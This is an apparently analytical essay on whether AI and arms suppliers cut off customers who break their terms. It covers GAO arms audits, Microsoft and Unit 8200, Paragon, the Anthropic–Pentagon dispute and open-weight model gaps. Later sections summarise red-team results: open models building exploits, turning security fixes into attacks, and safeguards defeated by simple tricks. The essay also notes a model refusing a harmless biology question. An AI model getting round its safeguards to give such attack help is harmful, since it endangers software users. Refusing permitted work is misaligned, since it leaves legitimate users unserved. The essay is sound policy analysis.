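A supplier that catches a violator still has to decide whether to cut it off. AI companies constantly close small accounts, because each is worth very little to them. A supplier that suspends arms sales to an ally, or cloud services to an army, loses money and goodwill. These cases are therefore a better test of q, the probability in the deterrence formula that a supplier withdraws access from a violator it has caught.

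### What became of 158 arms incidents

When a foreign government may have broken the terms of an American arms transfer, the State Department is supposed to investigate and decide how to respond. GAO's September 2025 audit examined how the department had handled the 158 incidents the Pentagon was tracking in February 2025.

| What the State Department had recorded | Open cases | Closed cases |
|---|---|---|
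| Some information on status or findings | 20 | 62 |
| No information | 33 | 43 |
| Total | 53 | 105 |

The department had known about 23 of the open cases for more than three years. Of the 62 closed cases with some information, 30 lacked a clear finding, such as whether a violation had occurred. Only 32 of the 158 incidents therefore had a clear outcome on record. Staff at one embassy heard nothing back about theirs and assumed the department had found no violations.

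Some of this is just poor record-keeping, since officials told GAO they look into every incident they hear about. But in some cases nobody had done so. In 2022 the department heard that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The Pentagon's tracker recorded the missile's serial number and listed the case as closed in 2024, but the responsible official said he had not investigated it. Another official could not remember a 2020 report that a military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation.

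GAO selected 12 incidents involving 12 governments and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those governments while the incidents were under investigation. The figure doesn't show that the United States rewarded violators, because GAO chose the incidents for variety, and some may have been minor or not violations at all. It would also be strange to stop all sales to a country for several years because of one unproven allegation.

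In another case, a foreign partner may have tampered with an American weapon in November 2023, and the State Department had not finished investigating by February 2025. This delay is harder to excuse because the government was considering giving the same partner more weapons of a similar kind, and officials needed the result to decide sensibly.

The department does sometimes act on violations. After confirming that one government had made an unauthorised transfer, it paused security assistance to that country and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there.

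This makes q very hard to estimate. GAO describes three violations that the department confirmed in writing, one of which led to the pause. Counting only those, q is about a third. If all 158 incidents were violations and there were no other pauses, q is below 1%. With the earlier baseline values (p = 0.5 and L = 87), the threat would deter violations worth up to about 15 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. The true value of q is presumably somewhere between, but the department's records are too thin to narrow it down. A government that has broken its terms and heard nothing will also have that experience to judge q by.

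### Why violations go unpunished

Part of the explanation is bureaucratic. Pentagon staff find and log the incidents, but the State Department investigates them. One State Department office took over the job from another in about 2019, and six years later the department's manual still did not assign it to anyone. Investigators had no required steps or deadlines, and they told GAO that other duties competed for their time.

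Embassy staff also have mixed incentives. The same people manage the arms programmes, maintain relations with the local military and check for violations. They may keep quiet about violations to avoid upsetting the partner, as the case of the badly secured night-vision devices showed.

American arms transfers and related security services reached a record $117.9 billion in fiscal year 2024. GAO does not list this money among its reasons for weak enforcement, but it probably has some influence. A finding that a large buyer broke the terms could anger the buyer, the American manufacturers that supply it, and the diplomats who need its help on other issues. Officials can avoid these disputes while the case stays open.

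The legal penalty for a substantial violation is the loss of eligibility for further transfers, and this severity may make the problem worse. Officials who think the penalty is far too harsh for a particular violation have a reason to avoid making a formal finding, just as the supplier in the earlier example was less likely to impose a 24-month suspension than a 12-month one. They might more often use a smaller penalty, such as holding back one delivery until the recipient repairs a storeroom.

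Congress could apply pressure, but it rarely hears about violations. The department must tell Congress about a substantial violation that "may have occurred", so it isn't supposed to wait for proof. It must also report any unauthorised transfer that did occur. Between January 2019 and the audit, it reported three violations. It could not show that it had decided whether more than 150 other incidents had to be reported.

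A written procedure doesn't guarantee action either. In 2023 the State Department adopted one for reports that foreign forces had harmed civilians with American weapons. Officials analyse the incident, assess what it means for policy, then decide on a response. The Washington Post reported in October 2024 that the department had received nearly 500 reports about Israel's use of American weapons in Gaza, and that none had reached the final stage.

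President Biden tried to add a condition that applied before any violation. His National Security Memorandum 20 (NSM-20), issued in February 2024, required recipients to promise in writing that they would use American weapons in line with international humanitarian law and would not arbitrarily block US-backed humanitarian aid in conflict zones. Countries in active conflict had 45 days to provide "credible and reliable" assurances or face a pause in transfers, and others had 180 days.

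In a May 2024 report, the administration accepted the assurances of all seven countries it had identified as being in active conflict, including Israel and Ukraine. It also found it "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with its legal obligations or with best practice for protecting civilians, though it said it lacked complete information about individual strikes. The deadline for assurances got governments to sign, which was easy to verify, but the administration kept supplying Israel despite doubts about its conduct.

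President Trump's administration rescinded the memorandum in February 2025, about a year after Biden issued it. The underlying arms laws stayed in force. But a recipient has much less reason to change a long-standing practice to meet a condition it expects to disappear after the next election.

### Banning small customers

AI companies cut off ordinary users much more readily. Anthropic reports on its transparency page that it banned about 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025. Users filed about 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed about 1,700 bans.

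About 3% of appeals succeeded. If the same share of all bans were mistaken, Anthropic would have wrongly banned around 47,000 accounts in six months. But people banned by mistake are probably more likely to appeal than someone running thousands of fake accounts, so the real share could be much lower. It could also be higher if honest users gave up or reviewers missed mistakes.

The number of bans isn't a good measure of how strict a supplier is either. One fraudster can account for thousands of bans, and many banned users can return under another name. A supplier also loses very little revenue by banning a small customer. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $480 over two years. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, the equivalent of about 417,000 such subscriptions.

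In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is good evidence that a supplier will enforce a condition even when it loses revenue by doing so. But the condition was about the firms' ownership, so Anthropic did not have to prove that any of them had misused a model.

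### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft withdrew services from a state customer over its conduct, although it had first cleared that customer. In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) reported that it had reviewed its dealings with Israel's defence ministry by interviewing dozens of employees, examining documents and hiring an outside firm. It found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or that anyone had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

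On 6 August, a joint investigation by the Guardian and the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had been using Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022 to store intercepted phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The Guardian found that Microsoft servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*).

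Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. Microsoft's standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians, so the customer had clearly violated them if the report was right. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said the reviewers used the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and emails, and did not look at the customer's content.

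These records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It did not end all its work for the Israeli military, and Smith said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

Withdrawing only some services let Microsoft stop the use it objected to without disconnecting hospitals or leaving Israeli networks open to attack, and left it with other services to withdraw later. Microsoft also had less to lose, which made the decision easier. But Unit 8200 lost only the services it had already had time to replace.

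Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data, so there was "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the armed forces. The officials had reason to play down the loss, but the Guardian reported, citing unnamed sources, that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands in early August and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

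The cut-off came 50 days after the first report. Moving all 11,500 terabytes in that time would have required a connection of about 21 gigabits per second, which is well within the reach of a large cloud customer. Microsoft could have frozen the account as soon as it saw the article, but it would have been acting on a newspaper's allegation against a customer that its own review had just cleared. A supplier could instead block only large outward transfers during a review, but even that could endanger people if the customer needed the data for an emergency.

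Berger argues that technology companies may have to act as a check on surveillance because courts and other government bodies tend to defer to the security services. But in this case, the check depended heavily on journalists. Microsoft had the relevant business records in May but found the violation only after someone told it what to look for. Berger also worries about how well companies can judge such programmes, and warns that if they withdraw services often, security agencies may stop relying on them.

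### A contract said to forbid withdrawal

Israel may already have guarded against this with its other cloud suppliers. In 2021 it signed a $1.2 billion contract with Google and Amazon, known as Project Nimbus. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, that the contract bars the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their ordinary terms of service. According to the report, a company that did so would face financial penalties and legal action.

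If the report is accurate, the agreement keeps q close to zero, however well Google or Amazon could detect misuse. A supplier might still break the contract in an extreme case, but it would face penalties.

The documents also reportedly describe a secret signal for when a foreign court obtains Israeli data and forbids the company to tell Israel. The company would pay the Israeli government a sum in shekels based on the foreign country's dialing code. For example, a payment of 3,900 shekels would indicate Italy, whose code is +39.

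Both companies denied evading their legal obligations. Amazon said that it had a rigorous process for handling lawful orders for customer data and no procedures for getting around its confidentiality duties. Google said it was absurd to suggest that it was involved in illegal activity. These replies are mainly about the secret signal, rather than how the services are used. Google has said elsewhere that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service, and that the contract isn't aimed at sensitive military or intelligence work. That is hard to reconcile with the reported clause, unless Google means that the terms apply but it has given up the right to enforce them by cutting off access.

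A large buyer has the most influence over the terms before it signs, while suppliers are competing for the contract. Google and Amazon might each have preferred to keep a right to withdraw, but either may have feared that insisting on it would lose the contract to a competitor.

### Paragon's break with Italy

Paragon, an Israeli spyware company, went further than Microsoft and ended a government's access altogether. Its product, Graphite, can secretly read messages on a target's phone. Paragon sells it to governments on terms that forbid targeting journalists and other members of civil society.

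In January 2025, WhatsApp said that someone had used Paragon's spyware against about 90 of its users. One of them was Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the Italian news site Fanpage. The following week, the Guardian and the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that Paragon had terminated its contracts with Italy. The Italian government first denied that it had lost access and then said that the two sides had agreed to suspend the service.

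An Italian parliamentary committee concluded in a June report that the intelligence services had lawfully used Graphite on activists who rescue migrants at sea, but found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato. Paragon then said it had offered the Italian authorities a way to check whether anyone had used its system against him, and had ended the contracts when they declined. The committee disputed this and described the termination as a joint decision.

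A few days later, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported forensic evidence of Graphite on another Fanpage journalist's phone. The group did not establish which government was responsible, so it remains unproven that Italy broke the terms.

Paragon says it did not need to prove this, because it ended the contracts over the customer's refusal to allow a check. An AI supplier could write the same rule into its terms for customers whose use it can't see, such as those running a model on a classified network. Similarly, in the arms trade, refusal to cooperate is the most common reason for an unfavourable Blue Lantern result. A government with real secrets would sometimes refuse for good reasons, so the supplier would lose some honest customers. But without the rule, a violator could protect itself just by refusing to answer questions.

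Paragon also had its own reasons to drop Italy as a customer. It had promoted itself as more responsible than other spyware makers, and several governments were watching how it handled the scandal, so keeping Italy could have hurt its business more than losing the contract.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the customer punished the supplier. The conflict began over two conditions that Anthropic would not remove.

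American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 their terms were looser than those for commercial customers, allowing uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were "a purely contractual limit", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

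If the Pentagon had broken either rule, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a contractor, a leak or a journalist, so the chance of detection was already very low. Anthropic's strongest possible response would have been to refuse to supply the next model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. He also thought AI made possible kinds of domestic surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

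Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would not have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The court later noted that these threats contradicted each other, since declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk implies that it is a danger to national security, while invoking the Act implies that it is essential to national security.

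Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

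Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 defence procurement provision | A 2018 supply-chain security act |
| The risk it covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person" |
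| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

The California court, under Judge Rita Lin, held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. It also blocked the wider ban and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation. On 4 March Emil Michael, a senior official, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here", two days after writing the memorandum that called the company an unacceptable threat. The government was also discussing the use of Mythos with Anthropic. Lin said that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, a much narrower power than it had claimed.

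The appeals court thought the Pentagon had a real operational worry. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use old versions forever (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*).

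The majority has a point about dependence. Like an arms exporter that can withhold the next delivery, an AI supplier has power over a customer that needs each new model. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, made the related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the Pentagon faces too much uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses.

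This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to treat an openly stated condition as sabotage. Anthropic had told the Pentagon in advance exactly what it would not permit. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law required deliberate deception or subversion. She warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

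One episode suggests that monitoring such a customer could be hard. A supplier that can't see how a customer uses its model has to ask, and Anthropic was penalised partly for asking. In his memorandum, Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court, the operation was the January raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop it. The Pentagon still treated the question as evidence of risk.

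The case also shows that a supplier may lose far more than the contract in dispute. The Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, while Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, at least ten times as much. Anthropic is suing over those losses, however, so it has a reason to estimate them generously. Other suppliers that might have risked one contract to keep a condition may not be willing to risk their sales to every other agency and defence contractor too.

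On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

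By then the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reported that it had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August but took until about October, because Claude was built into several of its systems. One of these was Maven, which the defence contractor Palantir runs and the military uses to analyse intelligence. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had had no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Palantir has an interest in reassuring its customer, and the missed deadline suggests that replacing Claude took some work. Still, the Pentagon did it within about eight months, while expanding its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

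## What recipients can use instead

The Pentagon could drop Claude because Google, xAI and OpenAI were willing to take Anthropic's place. People in the arms trade often oppose conditions by arguing that a buyer they turn away will just go to someone else. *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023), a study from the Stimson Center think tank in Washington, points out that this argument conflicts with the other common defence of arms sales, that they give the United States influence. If a buyer can easily replace American weapons, selling them gives Washington little influence.

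### What makes a buyer dependent

Christian Catrina's book *Arms Transfers and Dependence* (1988), which the Stimson study relies on, lists five factors that determine how much a buyer depends on its supplier. All five have a counterpart for AI models.

| Factor | For weapons | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | How soon and how badly the buyer may need to fight | How urgently the recipient needs the capability |
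| Self-sufficiency | Whether the buyer can make its own weapons | Whether the recipient can train a model or run a downloaded one |
| Diversification | How many suppliers it already uses | Whether its systems already work with several models |
| Alternative suppliers | Who else makes the item, and whether the buyer can afford it, operate it and accept the politics | Which other models can do the task, and whether their suppliers will accept the recipient |
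| Parts and maintenance | Whether the buyer can keep its existing weapons working alone | Whether its software, data and staff depend on the supplier's service |

The first factor can both strengthen and weaken a supplier's leverage. A state that expects an invasion would suffer most from a break with its supplier, but Jenkins found that states with good reason to fear a threat are also more likely to spread their purchases among several suppliers. Similarly, a suspension would badly hurt a security firm whose clients are under attack, so it has the best reason to keep a second model ready.

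How easily a recipient can find a substitute also depends on the type of weapon. Factories in many countries make rifles of similar quality, but very few countries can build an advanced fighter jet. Many models now translate and write routine code well, so those capabilities are more like rifles. Building a complete attack on well-defended software was more like a fighter jet in April 2026, because few models could do it. For models, though, that kind of advantage may last only months.

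### Pakistan and Turkey

The United States has repeatedly cut off arms to Pakistan, most notably over its nuclear programme and its military coups. Pakistan turned to China, which has been its largest supplier since the 1960s and has provided more than 40% of its arms imports. China's share jumped during American suspensions. During the Cold War, though, China mostly sold Pakistan small arms and less advanced equipment. The Soviet Union could have offered better equipment, but Cold War politics ruled that out, so Pakistan bought almost nothing from it.

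Pakistan held on to its American F-16 fighters, which it valued for prestige as well as for combat. According to the Stimson Center, it made notable but narrow concessions to keep them supplied. American leverage was limited to the equipment China couldn't match, and that leverage has shrunk as China's equipment has improved. China and Pakistan now build a fighter together, the JF-17.

A suspension can make later ones less effective, as the US arms embargo on Turkey shows. Congress imposed the embargo after Turkey occupied part of Cyprus, and it lasted from 1975 to 1978. The shortage led Turkey to invest in its own arms industry, and it continued to do so after the embargo ended. Over the following decades, the imported share of its military equipment fell from about 70% to 30%. Turkey had other reasons to build up an industry, so the embargo doesn't account for the whole fall, but the United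 States probably lost some leverage for much longer than the three years the embargo lasted.

The later dispute over Russian air defences went differently. Turkey lost the F-35, as it had been warned it would, but did not replace it with a Russian fighter. Many observers took its threat to do so for bargaining. Turkey is the largest foreign operator of the F-16 and has built much of its maintenance system around it, so even a European replacement would have been expensive. Instead, it pressed Washington for more F-16s. By the time of the Stimson study, it had not activated the Russian system because it feared further sanctions and losing the chance to buy Western aircraft.

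Both buyers found substitutes, but slowly and only for some of what they had lost. A recipient of AI can become self-sufficient much faster because it can download a model that someone else has trained instead of building an industry. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes one from August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips trailed the best models by a year or less.

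### How far behind the open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the only alternative that no supplier can refuse to a banned recipient. If every closed supplier banned a recipient, it would lose at most the difference in capability between the best closed model and the best open-weight model, not counting the trouble of switching.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out on 16 June 2026, four days after Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. But *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put its general ability level with GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. The assessment also found that GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software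 test that CAISI had kept private.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not.

Open-weight models keep catching up with closed models, which are also improving. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first time a public closed model scored as well and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released in November. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken it, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for January to May 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes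 as slightly wider than in October 2025.

UK AISI, a British government institute, measured the gap in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two sources used different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap widened again.

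| What was compared | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December 2026 |
| General ability (Raschka) | Amazon's Ergo, the best American one | 177 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Hacking (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

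Measuring the gap between models in months can hide a large difference in what they can do. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes gave models 41 known flaws in a browser's software. The strongest closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why such a strong general model was weak at these tasks.

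Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by a security testing firm, locates the closed models' advantage mostly in their reliability over long operations. An attacker may not need reliability. With a 10% chance each time, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. (The simulated network had no defenders, though. In a real one, nine failed attempts might well alert somebody.)

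There seems to be no comparable estimate in months for biology, and the evidence is thin. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) described an attempt to train the company's own open-weight model to be as dangerous as possible. The resulting model still fell short of o3, a closed model, on the biology and hacking tests, but many newer models have been released since. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological ability from earlier models, with no distinct jump. If the leading models are improving slowly in biology, other models can catch up more easily.

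In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), an expert, Joshua Quick, graded several models' reports on a laboratory technique. Two open-weight models scored 85% and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. The newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question and one grader can't establish a general ranking, and the question had nothing to do with weapons. But the result suggests that a biologist whom Anthropic refuses may sometimes get an answer at least as good from an open-weight model.

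### The gap on the task the recipient needs

A supplier's leverage depends on how much better its model is than the alternatives at the work the recipient wants done. CAISI's July scores make it possible to compare what a recipient cut off from Mythos Preview would have lost on different tasks. The last two columns show the fall in score if the recipient could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and if it had only the best open-weight model in the test.

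| Task | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Best open-weight model | Loss with GPT-5.5 | Loss with open weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building browser exploits | 57.2 | 40.7 | 21.4 | 16.5 | 35.8 |
| Hacking puzzles | 65.6 | 70.5 | 39.3 | None | 26.3 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 80.1 | 78.0 | 43.8 | 2.1 | 36.3 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 92.9 | 95.5 | 91.4 | None | 1.5 |

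A tutoring company that wanted answers to science questions could have ignored a threat from Anthropic, but a firm that built exploits could not have. An average of the four rows would not describe either company. The scores don't measure money, and a few points may be worth a lot if they determine whether an exploit works.

CAISI ran the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the table reflects a vetted customer's access better than the public's. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards. Someone whom the public version of a closed model would block can get more help from a weaker model that doesn't refuse. A misuser banned from the closed model may then lose nothing, because its safeguards were already blocking the help they wanted.

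Honest users can be in the same position. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Price also matters, since UK AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on tasks that both models always solved.

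How quickly leverage fades depends on whether the recipient needs a fixed level of ability or needs to stay ahead. Suppose open-weight models are always four months behind. A criminal who needs a model just good enough to break into one company's old software has to wait at most four months after a closed model first reaches that level. In the earlier example of a 12-month suspension, a full substitute arriving after four months cuts the largest gain the threat can deter from 35 to about 14. If the supplier takes two months to investigate before it acts, half of that four-month wait is already over.

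By contrast, a banned software company whose competitors still have the best model stays four months behind them for as long as the ban lasts, because their models keep improving too. The same gap can therefore give an ambitious company a fairly strong reason to behave well, but it gives a patient criminal, whom the supplier worries about more, hardly any.

### The cost of switching

A recipient that has found a good substitute still has to move to it. For someone who only sends questions through an API, this can take minutes. The biology comparison cost $4.59 and used a single routing service to reach all its models, which came from at least three companies. With such a service, changing supplier may mean little more than changing the model's name in a settings file.

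Switching models takes longer when the model is part of a larger system. The customer may have written hundreds of instructions to suit one model's behavior, connected it to internal databases and trained staff to spot its typical mistakes. The customer has to test all of this again with the new model, and in a hospital or a bank the testing may take longer than the programming. The customer may also have prepaid for a year of cloud services that don't offer the substitute. The Pentagon needed about eight months to replace Claude, although it had willing suppliers and plenty of money.

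These costs give a supplier some leverage even when a rival's model is just as good, but the customer pays most of them only once. A company that has rebuilt its software to work with two models can switch between them at little cost, so a second threat will worry it much less than the first. Coding models can also do a growing share of the rebuilding, which probably makes switching cheaper every year.

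A threat to withdraw access can itself prompt a recipient to start switching suppliers. The Stimson Center argues that narrow suspensions and tailored conditions are less likely to push a buyer to another supplier than a broad embargo, which leaves the buyer no choice. If an AI supplier suspends only the hacking features of a company's account, the company has less reason to move its accounting software too.

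### When suppliers act together

Turkey had fewer options because its other Western suppliers often followed similar policies. After Turkey attacked Kurdish groups in northern Syria in 2019, several EU countries suspended arms sales, and EU foreign ministers agreed to take "strong national positions" on exports to Turkey. Turkish forces use NATO-standard equipment, so weapons from these countries would have been the easiest to integrate.

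The same logic applies to the CAISI scores. If only Anthropic had refused to supply a firm that wanted to rewrite programs in another language, the firm could have used GPT-5.5 and lost 2.1 points. If OpenAI had also refused, and the firm could find no other supplier of closed models, it would have lost 36.3 points. Together, the two companies could have had strong leverage over the firm, even though neither had much alone.

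So far the companies mostly share evidence of abuse, as Anthropic did after the distillation campaigns. A shared list of suspicious network addresses or payment patterns raises the chance that another supplier will recognise a banned user, but that supplier still decides for itself whether to ban them too.

One reason for suppliers to share only technical evidence, and decide separately whom to refuse, is that this carries less risk under competition law. A company can generally choose its own customers, but competition authorities are much more suspicious when competitors agree on whom to refuse. Suppliers could use a joint blacklist to punish a customer for bargaining over prices, and claim it was for safety.

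Rivalry weakens coordination further, since a supplier can win customers by agreeing to serve those its rivals refuse. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that Project Glasswing included Google and Microsoft but conspicuously left out OpenAI. But OpenAI built a similar programme of its own. When suppliers set matching conditions, recipients can have fewer alternatives, even if the suppliers never discussed those conditions.

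But one supplier outside the group can undo much of this. In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released the weights to everyone. After that, American companies that agreed to cut off a recipient could deprive it of at most the advantage their models had over GLM-5.3.

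### What a short lead can still do

A lead of a few months does little to discipline a recipient that can wait, but it may be long enough to repair some software. Just Security describes both Glasswing and OpenAI's programme as attempts to give defenders a head start. This can work even if no recipient fears losing access, as long as the defenders finish before attackers get an equally good model.

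Anthropic's account of how this turned out, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. It concludes that the head start is over, because GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself and simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. GLM-5.3's weights came out within five months of Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to need another 6 to 12 months, but the first took less than three.

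The software's owners would together have to fix about 67 flaws a day to get through 10,000 in five months. Users then have to install the new version, and until they do, a published fix can help an attacker. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model inferred the flaw from each fix and built working attacks on six recent versions, for around $1,000 each. A defender who uses the lead to publish thousands of fixes therefore also gives attackers information they can use against users who haven't updated.

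Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that restricting access has hurt defenders instead of attackers. Attackers can now run GLM-5.2, a capable open-weight model, without a supplier monitoring them, and Saxe expects criminals to start renting it to each other, while most defenders can't get Mythos. This is a fair complaint about how few defenders had access in June, but a weaker argument for having released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, because attackers would then have had the stronger model too, two months before GLM-5.2 existed.

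Those months are also worth much more to some defenders than to others. A browser maker can send a fix to most of its users within days or weeks. The operator of a power station may have to wait for a planned shutdown to change its control software, and that wait could easily use up the whole lead.

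## Whether withdrawing access changes behaviour

A head start helps defenders even if no recipient behaves better as a result. But suppliers also withdraw weapons or services hoping to change how the recipient behaves. Political scientists have tested whether this works for military aid and arms embargoes, and the average results are discouraging, although some suspensions seem to have worked.

### More aid, less cooperation

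Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011), in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, asked whether American military aid increases recipients' cooperation with the United States. They measured cooperation from 1990 to 2004 with events data, which record actions between governments, such as signing an agreement or issuing a threat. They also accounted for how similar each government's preferences were to Washington's, because governments that already agree with the United States often cooperate without aid.

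They compared three theories. In "arms for influence", cooperation rises with aid. In "lonely superpower", governments that depend on aid defy the United States to avoid looking like its puppets. In "reverse leverage", the United States comes to depend on the recipient for bases, intelligence or oil, and the recipient exploits this.

The data fitted reverse leverage best. With limited exceptions, governments cooperated less as their aid increased. Governments that received aid also cooperated less than those that received none, according to Sullivan's summary in the Scholars Strategy Network's *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?*

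American aid often rose after a recipient became less cooperative and tended to fall after it became more cooperative. A government that noticed this pattern had little reason to fear that cooperating less would lead to a cut.

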